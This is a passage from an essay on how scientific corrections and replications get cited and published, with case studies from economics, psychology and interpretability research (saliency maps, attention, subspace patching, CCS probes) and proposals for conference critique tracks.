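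Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found much the same across their three projects. After the replications appeared, the yearly gap of about 16 citations narrowed by just over one, a change that could easily be due to chance. They also read a sample of later papers that cited the failed studies, and only 12% acknowledged the failure or mentioned conflicting evidence. This is higher than von Hippel's 3% partly because it includes papers that mentioned the problem without citing the replication.

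The main contrary result comes from *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023), in which Clark, Connor and Isch estimated an average citation decline of 14% for 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. The decline grew over time. This result may be compatible with von Hippel's, because his sample was less than half as large and gave him less chance of detecting a modest effect. But a 14% decline is still small for a finding that may be false, since a paper with 50 citations a year would still get 43.

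These estimates are difficult to make because citations rise and fall with age anyway. A common solution, called difference-in-differences, is to subtract the change in a comparison group:

$$\text{effect} = (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

If papers that failed to replicate drop from an average of 60 citations a year to 50 after the replications, and papers that replicated drop from 40 to 38, the estimated effect of failing is −10 − (−2) = −8 citations a year. This estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the failed papers were already losing citations faster because they had been fashionable, the failed replications may have had no effect.

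Coupé and Reed (2023), in *Do Replications Make a Difference?*, argue that papers that fail to replicate already have different citation trends before the replication. They matched each of 204 replicated economics papers with papers that nobody had replicated, and used those to predict its citations. In their preferred estimates, papers that failed to replicate received more citations than papers with positive or mixed replications. With looser matching, failed papers had a small citation penalty that was not statistically significant.

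Publishing a correction prominently doesn't seem to help much either. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) looked at comments in the *American Economic Review*, a top economics journal. Comments are short papers that challenge an article the journal has already published. They plotted each original article's yearly citations and saw no drop after the comment, even when it raised serious problems. They judged this by eye, so they could have missed a decline of the size that Clark and colleagues reported.

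*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) examined four psychology replications in which many laboratories together strongly contradicted a prominent finding. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The slow path to self-correction in science*, which reported on the preprint, researchers kept citing the original studies at a similar rate. Favourable citations fell slightly and critical ones rose slightly, but most papers ignored the contradiction.

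Retraction has a clearer effect. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, found that citations fall after a retraction, and fall more for highly cited papers, whose retractions also get more attention online. A retraction notice appears on the paper itself, whereas readers must find a replication separately. This suggests that corrections would have more influence if readers saw them next to the original. However, some papers are retracted for fraud, so the comparison does not prove that a similar notice would work for honest mistakes.

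In *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, Wallrich and Röseler (2026) are working with a database of over 1,000 replications from many fields, which should give a more precise estimate. For now, the evidence from psychology and economics suggests a decline in citations of between zero and about 15%.

### Citations of the correction itself

A critic might care more about whether anyone cites the correction than about what happens to the original. Jeannette Banobi and colleagues did one of the first studies to count these citations, looking at seven influential papers in fisheries science and the 24 rebuttals they provoked. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* reports 2,982 citations for the originals and 323 for the rebuttals. The originals had 17 times as many citations per article per year.

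Some authors who cited a rebuttal had misunderstood it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) reports that Banobi and colleagues had to add a category they hadn't expected, for citations implying that the rebuttal agreed with the original paper. Such citations give the critic credit without correcting the error.

In economics, the ratio is similar to the one for the fisheries totals. Ankel-Peters and colleagues covered 56 comments on 53 papers, published between 2010 and 2020. *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?* (Coupé, Logchies and Reed, 2024) has the largest collection, with 428 replications and the papers they replicated. At one extreme, a 2021 replication by Choi and Zhao had four citations, while the 1997 Carhart paper it re-examined had gained over 2,700 in the same period. At the other, a 2006 replication by Mehlum and colleagues became more cited than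 the Sachs and Warner paper it replicated.

| Originals and corrections | Citations of originals | Citations of corrections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries: 7 papers, 24 rebuttals (totals) | 2,982 | 323 | 9.2 to 1 |
| *American Economic Review*: 53 papers, 56 comments (yearly mean, Google Scholar, February 2022) | 74 | 7 | 10.6 to 1 |
| Economics: 428 pairs (yearly mean, Scopus) | 35.11 | 3.19 | 11.0 to 1 |
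| Economics: the same 428 pairs (yearly median, Scopus) | 13.69 | 1.38 | 9.9 to 1 |
| Carhart; Choi and Zhao (since 2021, Scopus) | 2,724 | 4 | 681 to 1 |
| Sachs and Warner; Mehlum and colleagues (since 2006, Scopus) | 502 | 1,509 | 0.33 to 1 |

The counts for both economics samples start when the correction appeared, so the originals did not have more time to be cited. Experts also overlook corrections. In the *American Economic Review* and two related journals, Ankel-Peters and colleagues found 205 references to the criticised papers, only 41 of which came with a reference to the comment. This is not always negligence, because critics and original authors often disagreed in the team's survey about whether the original contribution still stood.

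Orley Ashenfelter, a former editor of the journal, told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that he believed comments did not earn the same "points" as other publications in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt, another former editor, suspected that many people thought it better to write a new paper that criticises the old one along the way.

However, a ratio of ten to one greatly exaggerates what the critic loses. People tend to replicate famous papers, and most critics could not have written a famous paper in the same time. Coupé and colleagues therefore compared replications with three groups of ordinary papers: papers from the same year that cited the same original, other papers the replicators published that year, and papers in the same journal issue. They divided each replication's citations by those of its comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means equal citations.

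| Comparison group | Median ratio | Replications with fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the same original | 0.52 to 0.95 | 51% to 72% |
| Other papers by the same authors | 0.78 to 1.00 | 50% to 55% |
| Papers in the same issue | 0.49 to 0.75 | 58% to 74% |

The lower ratio in each row uses the mean citation count of the comparison papers, and the higher one uses the median. A typical economics replication therefore gets from half as many citations as an ordinary paper to about the same number.

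Coupé and colleagues also report average ratios, which are misleading here. They look much better for replications, with an apparent benefit of up to 227%. Suppose replications and other papers were equally popular, and each got either one or four citations with equal probability. The four possible ratios would be 1, 4, 0.25 and 1, which average 1.56, so replications would seem to have a 56% advantage although there was no difference. The medians do not have this problem, so they are a better guide to what a critic can expect.

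Replications that contradict the original may be cited slightly more than those that confirm it. On average, replications that confirmed the original received 0.73 times as many citations as the average paper in the same issue, compared with 1.14 times for those with mixed or unclear results and 1.07 times for those that contradicted it. Only the difference between mixed and confirming results was statistically significant. The pattern fits Romero's point that refutations count as new, but supports it only weakly.

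One simple proposal for increasing the reward is that anyone who cites a finding should also cite its replications. Von Hippel recommends that journals require this and that search engines give replications higher priority. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) has since repeated the call to cite the two together. Such a rule would help both critics and readers, though someone would have to keep a list of which papers correct which.

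### Two widely cited critiques in interpretability

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for interpretability, but two well-known critiques show that a correction in that field can become more famous than most original research.

The first concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, such as the pixels that led it to recognise a dog. Researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that judging them this way was a mistake.

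"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. One replaces the numbers that a network has learned with random ones and draws the map again. The other trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so there is no real connection between image and label to learn. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change in both cases, but maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Maps from one of them, Guided Backprop, look very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. A person may find such a map convincing because it traces the dog in a photo, even though it doesn't show why the network chose the label "dog".

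Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the critique tenth in influence among all papers from NeurIPS 2018, one of the largest machine learning conferences, based on citations in papers and patents. A web page about the critique lists 2,324 citations without naming an index. These figures don't show whether the critique is cited as much as the papers that introduced the methods it criticised, or whether researchers stopped using those methods. A researcher might cite the critique's tests as a routine precaution and still use a method that failed them.

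In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) corrected the critique in turn, arguing that its experiments did not fully establish its conclusions because the choice of tasks had distorted the comparison. For example, if only one part of each image contains anything useful, maps for two very different networks could legitimately look alike, so an unchanged map would be weaker evidence against the method. Like economists who ignore comments on published papers, anyone who cites the original tests as a settled verdict on particular methods is ignoring this objection.

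The other critique is about attention, a mechanism in language models that gives each word of the input a weight, which sets how much the word contributes to the network's next step. Many researchers treated a high weight as a sign that the word explained the prediction. For example, if a model classified a film review as negative and gave the most weight to "dull", they might conclude that "dull" was the reason.

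In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on a range of language tasks. The UBC Wiki, a site for university course material, divides their argument into two conditions. If attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither condition held reliably. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures, which estimate how much a small change to each word would affect the output. They also found very different sets of weights that led to the same prediction.

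At another conference later that year, critics argued that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model instead of the attention weights alone. They proposed four tests of their own, the simplest of which gives every word the same weight. If the model does just as well, the task doesn't require attention, and experiments on it can't show much about whether attention explains anything. The response narrowed Jain and Wallace's claim but didn't show that attention weights are generally good explanations.

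The dispute did not harm their paper, which Paper Digest ranks fourth among papers from the 2019 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL).

### Why these critiques succeeded

One explanation is that researchers cite a critique when it gives them a test they can use on their own work. An ordinary refutation may leave readers with little to do except stop believing the original claim. A test is useful to everyone who develops a new method, including those uninterested in the original dispute.

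The saliency-map case fits this well. Padmanabhan and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the idea to networks that locate objects in images. The attention dispute fits less well. Jain and Wallace provided experiments that others could repeat, but their critics offered alternatives within months. People may have cited the original paper for its blunt title, or because it started the argument.

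Both critiques also challenged something that hundreds of researchers were doing, whereas a correction of one paper matters mainly to the people who rely on that paper. Both appeared at major conferences. Any of these features could explain the citations, and because the two critiques share all of them, it is impossible to tell from these cases alone which one was responsible.

Economics provides a rough check. Esther Duflo, another editor of the *American Economic Review*, told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that the journal publishes a comment if it overturns a very influential result or makes a methodological contribution. The comments that met this standard averaged only seven citations a year, so offering a useful method in a leading journal is probably not enough to get a correction cited often. The replication by Mehlum and colleagues that was cited more than the paper it replicated offered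 a new theory of why natural resources harm some economies and not others.

A better study of interpretability critiques would compare those that include a reusable test with those that do not, and would count obscure critiques too. Famous corrections are a biased sample because people know about them only if they succeeded. In the 428 economics pairs, 97.4% of replications had fewer citations than the original, and about 11 had at least as many. Someone who had heard of only those 11 would conclude that corrections are usually cited at least as much as the claims they correct. A fair sample in interpretability would have to include obscure work such as the comment articles in the online journal *Distill* and critical forum posts, many of which citation indexes may not cover.

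## How main conferences treat corrections

Machine learning researchers mostly publish at conferences, and the best-known general ones are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A correction accepted at one of these counts as a full publication. But the conferences are yearly, and after each one the organisers move on to the next year's papers.

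### When an accepted paper proves wrong

Journal editors can retract a paper or print an erratum, a notice of an error. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way for the authors or anyone else to attach an erratum. Nobody can force authors to withdraw a paper, and they rarely choose to, even when they admit a mistake.

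Under its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) can investigate breaches of its ethical rules at any time, including after publication, and the penalties include revoking a paper's publication status. The rules cover matters such as consent, privacy and fair pay for experiment participants. An honest mistake in an analysis does not break them, so this procedure is of little use to a critic.

As a result, readers may have to discover errors on their own. Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov's 2014 paper on Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Mikolov has publicly said his co-author's results were not reproducible, but readers would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

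Conferences treat corrections to prize-winning papers like any others. In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a paper claiming that a way of condensing training data also protects privacy. Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues replied in a preprint that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that the proof assumed something stronger than the result it was supposed to prove. A year later, Francesco Orabona argued on his blog that the main contribution of another ICML Outstanding Paper was eight years old.

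ICLR comes closest to having an official channel for corrections. Researchers can comment publicly on submissions through OpenReview, the website that hosts the conference's papers and reviews. Schaeffer and colleagues object that few people see these comments, that no independent expert checks them and that they carry little weight. In a comment on one ICLR 2025 submission, Schaeffer alleged that its authors had deliberately left out evidence against their claims. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviewers, rejected the submission, but the conference overruled the area chair and gave the paper a Spotlight, a mark of distinction. This is Schaeffer's account, and the paper's authors may see it differently.

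### What reviewers want from a critique

A critic can also submit the correction as a new paper, which competes with all other submissions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions (24.5%). If attempts were independent, a paper with average chances would have a 57% probability of being accepted within three attempts. If indifferent reviewers reduced its chance to, say, 15% per attempt, that probability would be 39%. Each extra attempt also delays the correction's archival publication by months.

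As written, the novelty criterion is not much of an obstacle to corrections. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, originality does not require an entirely new method, and new insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. However, reviewers must also judge significance, including whether other people are likely to use the paper's ideas or build on them, and whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work. A refutation may do badly on both questions.

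Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that reviewers do not ignore such guidelines, but use better performance on standard tests as a substitute for novelty and significance, which are hard to judge. A researcher who reimplements and compares existing methods could have proposed a new method instead, with a much higher chance of publication. Karl and colleagues do think that papers exposing weaknesses in established methods get published more often than papers about new methods that failed, but they give no acceptance rates for either. They disclose that some of their own papers were rejected for uncompetitive results.

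Interpretability has fewer standard tests on which a paper can beat earlier work. A new mechanism or method probably takes the place of a better score, which would explain why critics so often include one with their criticism, as both later teams did in the dispute over group operations.

Adding new material to a correction can improve it, because a critic who explains why a result went wrong will usually teach readers more than one who only reports that it did. But the correction has to wait until the new material is ready, and reviewers who dislike that material may reject both. The title and abstract will also tend to focus on the new method, so people who rely on the original paper may never notice the correction.

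### The dispute over subspace patching

In ordinary activation patching, researchers replace all the activations of one component. A component may carry several kinds of information, so some researchers replace only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. This is the simplest case of subspace patching. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find a direction that changes the network's output in the intended way when patched.

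Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a direction may change the output even though the network does not normally use it. They illustrated this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then into one output y:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input. The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third passes the input to the output.

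To patch along a direction v of length one, a researcher takes the hidden numbers h′ from another input and computes

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose the network is processing x = 1 and the other input is 5. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If the patched direction represents the input, the output should change from 1 to 5.

| Direction v | Hidden numbers after patching | Output |
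|---|---|---|
| First number only: (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number only: (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number only: (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second equally: (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the first or second number alone does nothing, but patching along their combination works perfectly. Only the first number makes the two inputs differ along this direction, but the patch spreads that difference over both numbers. This sets the second number to 2, which never happens in normal use, and raises the output by 4. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the input.

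Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2, using the task in which the model must predict that John gave the flowers to Mary. Earlier researchers had found components in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and components in later layers that use this signal. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in two places: a block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8 that had seemed to contribute little, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

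They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared after patching. At 100% the model has no preference, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Preference lost | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
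| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. The third row is Makelov and colleagues' main test for an illusion. They split the direction into a part that can affect later layers and a part that cannot, then patched only along the first part. If the network used the direction, leaving out the second part should have made little difference, but most of the effect vanished. They expect such directions to be common because the block passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the network.

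### The reply from the developers of DAS

Geiger and other developers of DAS replied two months later in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the Wu and colleagues who reconciled the accounts of group operations). They repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got almost the same results. Interventions changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the block. The two sides therefore agree on the data but disagree about how to interpret it.

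Wu and colleagues take a change in only 4% of answers to mean that DAS found nothing in the block. In their own research they often see much higher figures, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. They also distrust the other measure, because a model's probability for the right name can fall from 0.505 to 0.5025, which halves its preference for that name, without changing its answer.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. Several components of GPT-2 share the signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. Three components with an effect this large would together change it. The model's average preference for the right name is strong, at odds of about 33 to 1. Losing 46.7% of that preference, on the logarithmic scale they used, leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even though the model still gives the right name.

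Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A method with trained parameters can fit one example almost perfectly without finding anything general. Wu and colleagues would train a direction on many examples and test it on new ones.

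Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for illusions rejects directions that are clearly genuine. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third hidden number carries the signal. Its direction splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. When they patched along the second part alone, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count even this direction as an illusion.

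That calculation uses the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than one, but the patching formula requires a length of exactly one. When the vector is rescaled, the patch gives exactly 5 and the genuine direction passes the test, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion even larger. The misleading direction also passes. The network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer can affect that output, and patching along that direction always gives 5. The example therefore provides little evidence about how well the test works in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs.

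The deeper disagreement is about what makes a direction genuine. Nothing forces a researcher to describe the tiny network by its three original neurons. Someone could instead use three new directions at right angles to each other:

- (1, 1, 0), which varies with the input and affects the output;
- (1, −1, 2), which varies with the input but has no effect on the output;
- (1, −1, −1), which could affect the output but never varies.

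In this description, the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal, and the other two are disconnected and dormant. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network. They argue that in GPT-2 a similar change of description would have to mix separate parts of the model, and that other evidence suggests those parts do different jobs. Wu and colleagues reply that such directions are facts about a network's geometry, and that a good method should be able to find them.

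The two sides disagree less in practice than the word "illusion" suggests. Neither would trust a direction just because patching it changes the output on the examples used to find it. Makelov and colleagues showed convincingly that such trust can be misplaced, though their evidence that this happens in real models depends partly on treating the layer 8 block as a separate unit.

### How the conferences handled the two papers

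Makelov and colleagues first published the argument of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* as a LessWrong post in 2023, then as a preprint that November. NeurIPS listed an earlier version of the paper in its 2023 programme, and ICLR accepted the paper as a poster in 2024. ICLR's reviewers and chairs therefore thought the work good enough to publish, but they did not necessarily endorse the term "illusion". Wu and colleagues posted their reply as a preprint in January 2024, which did not require peer review.

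Besides its warning, the accepted paper included an example of DAS working properly, in the residual stream. It also suggested why methods like ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it: the edit may activate a dormant pathway. Reviewers look for new results and explanations like these. Wu and colleagues also ran new experiments on how GPT-2 processes the names, but they presented their paper as a reply to someone else's, which would probably have made it harder to publish at a conference.

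Geiger is an author of both the reply and the ICLR version of the critique, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The ICLR version adds that the effect seems strongest when a method overfits a small dataset, which is close to one of the objections in the reply. Wu and colleagues thanked all three original authors for comments on a draft and praised their work. The criticised side therefore had some influence on the official version, but only because the researchers were on good terms. The abstract that ICLR displays for *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* does not mention the reply, so a reader could easily miss it.

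### The proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR create an official track for papers that challenge influential machine learning research, including the submitters' own. A submission could report a failed reproduction or dispute an assumption, an analysis or the conclusions drawn from sound experiments.

They chose "Refutations and Critiques" over "Reproducibility" because its scope is wider. Their main example is model collapse, the idea that AI models will deteriorate as they train on text and images made by earlier models. The original experiments were reproducible, so repeating them would have confirmed the alarming result. But in those experiments, each new model trained only on the output of the one before it. When other researchers kept the real data and added the artificial data to it, the models deteriorated little or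 not at all.

Reviewers for the track would use four criteria:

- Rigour. The evidence must be strong enough for reviewers to assess it independently.
- Substance. The critique must deal with the central claims, methods or assumptions of the original. Reviewers should reject papers that only complain about minor details or about who deserves credit for an idea.
- Constructiveness. Critics should help to correct the record, keep a professional tone and discuss the research instead of the people who did it.
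- Significance. A critique is worth more if the original work is influential and if it changes what many researchers believe.

Orabona, who co-wrote the proposal, might have had trouble meeting the second criterion. His blog post about the ICML award was largely about whether the winning idea was new, which is close to a dispute over credit.

The criticised authors would have a special role in the review. Reviewers could check that these authors knew about the objections and had a proper chance to respond. The conference might have to drop anonymous review, because a critic may need to cite a public exchange with the original authors as evidence. It would also link each critique to the paper it criticises, as a journal links an erratum. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot but do not say how long it should last or how the organisers would judge it.

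They include a sample submission that critiques an ICLR 2025 paper about min-p sampling, a method for choosing a language model's next word. The critique concludes that the paper's own evidence does not support its central claim. One of the criticised authors is Andreas Kirsch, himself a critic who met indifferent reviewers at Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR).

### Objections to the track

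Main tracks already accept some critiques, and a few win awards. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which networks learn by trial and error, and found that many of the reported improvements were not real. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this as a success that came too late, since some of the results were six years old. They also argue that indifferent reviewers often make critiques harder to publish.

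A special track might attract petty or hostile submissions, and researchers with highly cited papers could face organised campaigns. Schaeffer and colleagues would rely on the four criteria and the right of reply to prevent this. They also point out that critics already argue on social media, where disputes can turn into personal attacks and the person with more followers has an advantage. Moving some of those arguments into peer review could reduce hostility overall.

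The critiques might also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that reviewers and authors could need several rounds of discussion to catch mistakes, which would be hard to fit into a conference schedule. In 2025, some authors asked NeurIPS why they could not respond when area chairs raised new problems late in the process. The conference chairs answered that doing this fairly would add weeks to the process and derail planning. A track that gives both critics and criticised authors a proper hearing would probably need its own schedule.

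Schaeffer and colleagues do not discuss the burden on reviewers as an objection to their track, although they complain elsewhere that submissions have grown much faster than the supply of qualified reviewers. The number of critiques might be manageable. If it equaled 1% of 2025 submissions, NeurIPS would review about 216 more papers. But each reviewer would need to understand two papers, and perhaps the code for both. The best-qualified reviewers would also often be friends or rivals of the authors.

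Hiring committees might also regard the track as second-rate. Schaeffer and colleagues want it to be as prestigious as the main track, and they model it on the Datasets and Benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021. NeurIPS had found that its usual criteria did not suit work on datasets and benchmarks and that researchers had too little incentive to do it. That track still runs, now as Evaluations & Datasets, so a separate track can last. However, researchers can use a good dataset for years, which is not true of most critiques, so a new track would not automatically bring its authors the same recognition.

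Several of the proposal's authors write refutations. Schaeffer has criticised claims that artificial networks spontaneously develop the same navigation cells as mammals, and Kazdan, Gerstgrasser and Donoho have worked on the critiques of model collapse. They know from experience how reviewers treat this work, but they would benefit from an easier way to publish it. The proposal does not compare the acceptance rates of critiques and other submissions, which would be the best evidence that a new track is necessary.

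Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the Position Paper Track of NeurIPS 2025. The conference also included it in a panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, alongside papers on AI-generated surveys and on the conference's role in AI policy.

### Negative results at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS made a smaller change the following year. In *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) asked main-track authors to label each submission as General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility or Negative Results. All five types use the same review form, but reviewers interpret the criteria differently for each. Authors cannot change the type after submission.

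Under the NeurIPS guidelines, a Negative Results paper must be highly significant and original. It must explain why an experiment failed, using careful experiments, proofs or both. The result should change how researchers approach an important question, and it must contradict something that many of them believe. Critics do not have to offer a solution to the problem they have found.

NeurIPS gives two examples of suitable papers. In one, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score generally cannot satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. In the other, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that the standard explanations of why models work on new data could not account for the success of neural networks. Both papers overturned widespread assumptions rather than checking one specific paper.

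Makelov and colleagues' paper might have qualified, because many researchers assumed that a successful patch had found something the network uses. Most of the corrections described so far would have more difficulty, and a successful replication has almost no chance under this label. Second Look's replication of the work on adversarial attacks confirmed the main claims and found some numbers were off, which is useful but not surprising.

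The originality requirement could also discourage early corrections. Two weeks after a paper comes out, few people believe its claim yet, so a correction does not contradict a popular belief. Three years later, the same correction would be much more surprising, but other researchers would have wasted more time. The significance criterion in Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal has a similar drawback, since a new paper has had little time to become influential.

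Acceptance figures for the different types do not seem to be public, so it is too early to tell whether the new label helps. Critics also have other options at NeurIPS. The conference assigns a critical study of AI in healthcare to the Evaluations & Datasets track because it is mainly about testing, and an attack on the benchmarks used in graph learning to the Position Paper Track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), a post on the conference's blog, announces the papers accepted by the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a yearly programme for studies that test published claims.

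A critic could also publish a correction in a journal first. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists 88 journal papers that their authors can present at the main conference in December, 64 of them from TMLR. TMLR accepts papers all year, so a critic could have a correction reviewed there without waiting for a conference deadline and still present it at NeurIPS. Judging by their titles, few if any of the 64 TMLR papers are checks on a particular earlier paper.

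## Forum posts and lab websites

A critic can publish a forum post the day it is finished, while a conference takes months to decide on a submission. Interpretability researchers mainly use LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site for research on making advanced AI safe. Anyone can join LessWrong and post without peer review. Only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum, and their posts there also appear on LessWrong.

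Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The score, called karma, affects how prominently a post appears, and votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. Moderators also promote some posts as "curated". In the comments, readers can question a single experiment, and the original researchers can reply. Once a year, LessWrong users review older posts, and about fifty get a prominent place on the site. The organisers hope the review measures lasting value better than karma does.

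### Contrast-Consistent Search

One claim drew corrections on the forums, in preprints and in a journal. In December 2022, Collin Burns and three colleagues released *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which appeared at ICLR the following year. They wanted to find out what a language model takes to be true, even when it writes something else. An ordinary probe needs examples that people have labelled true or false. Future models may answer questions that people cannot, and then nobody could supply the labels. Burns and colleagues therefore proposed a method that needs none, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It has four steps:

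1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations in one layer.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, do the same for the "No" texts, and rescale both groups. This should stop the probe from simply detecting the last word.
4. Train a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

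Training looks for the probe with the lowest loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. The second penalises indecision. Without it, a probe could give every text a probability of 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Inconsistency | Indecision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
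| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss does not use the correct answers. A probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as a perfect one, so researchers swap the two labels whenever accuracy is below 50%, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80% and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. In a forum post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns suggested that researchers might be able to recover superhuman beliefs from a model's activations. He also hypothesised that few other features in a model would look like truth, so researchers could check the handful of candidates.

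The method became very popular. Scott Emmons, who later wrote one of the corrections, guessed that this was because it came out soon after an influential report on the same problem, many alignment researchers were betting on interpretability at the time, and it expressed "truth" in mathematics and people wanted that to work.

### The forum posts

Doubts about CCS appeared on the Alignment Forum in the same month as the paper. Huben suspected that a model able to play many roles would contain many truth-like features, and that CCS might find any of them.

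Fabien Roger published experiments on this in March 2023. He trained a series of CCS probes, each of which had to use a direction at right angles to the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. If probes using 20 different directions are all accurate, far more directions could represent the model's beliefs than Burns had hoped.

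Roger also found that untrained probes with random weights scored well above 50%, partly because of the label swap. CCS still beat them, but comparing it with 50% had made it look better than it was. On new questions, the CCS loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, which a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. The CCS probes were often accurate without being consistent, although consistency was supposed to be the reason they worked. In the original paper's favour, a single probe trained on many kinds of question did almost as well as a separate probe for each.

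One of the method's authors replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the post but disputed some of the interpretation. He thought it mattered little whether Roger measured the loss on training data or new data, because the method uses no labels. Roger answered that most papers on unsupervised methods do have test data.

Another reader challenged Roger's claim that CCS was inefficient at finding the relevant information. Roger had removed one direction from the activations, which cut accuracy to about 50%, and concluded that the information was not redundant. The reader pointed out that a list of near-copies of one number is highly redundant, yet subtracting the average from every entry destroys the information. Roger conceded that his definition of redundancy was not generous, but the two still disagreed. The forum had no editor to ask for a revision or a third opinion, so readers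 had to decide for themselves who was right.

Roger warned in a footnote to his post that the original code had major bugs, and he recommended two alternatives. Anyone who downloaded the code without reading the post could easily have missed the warning.

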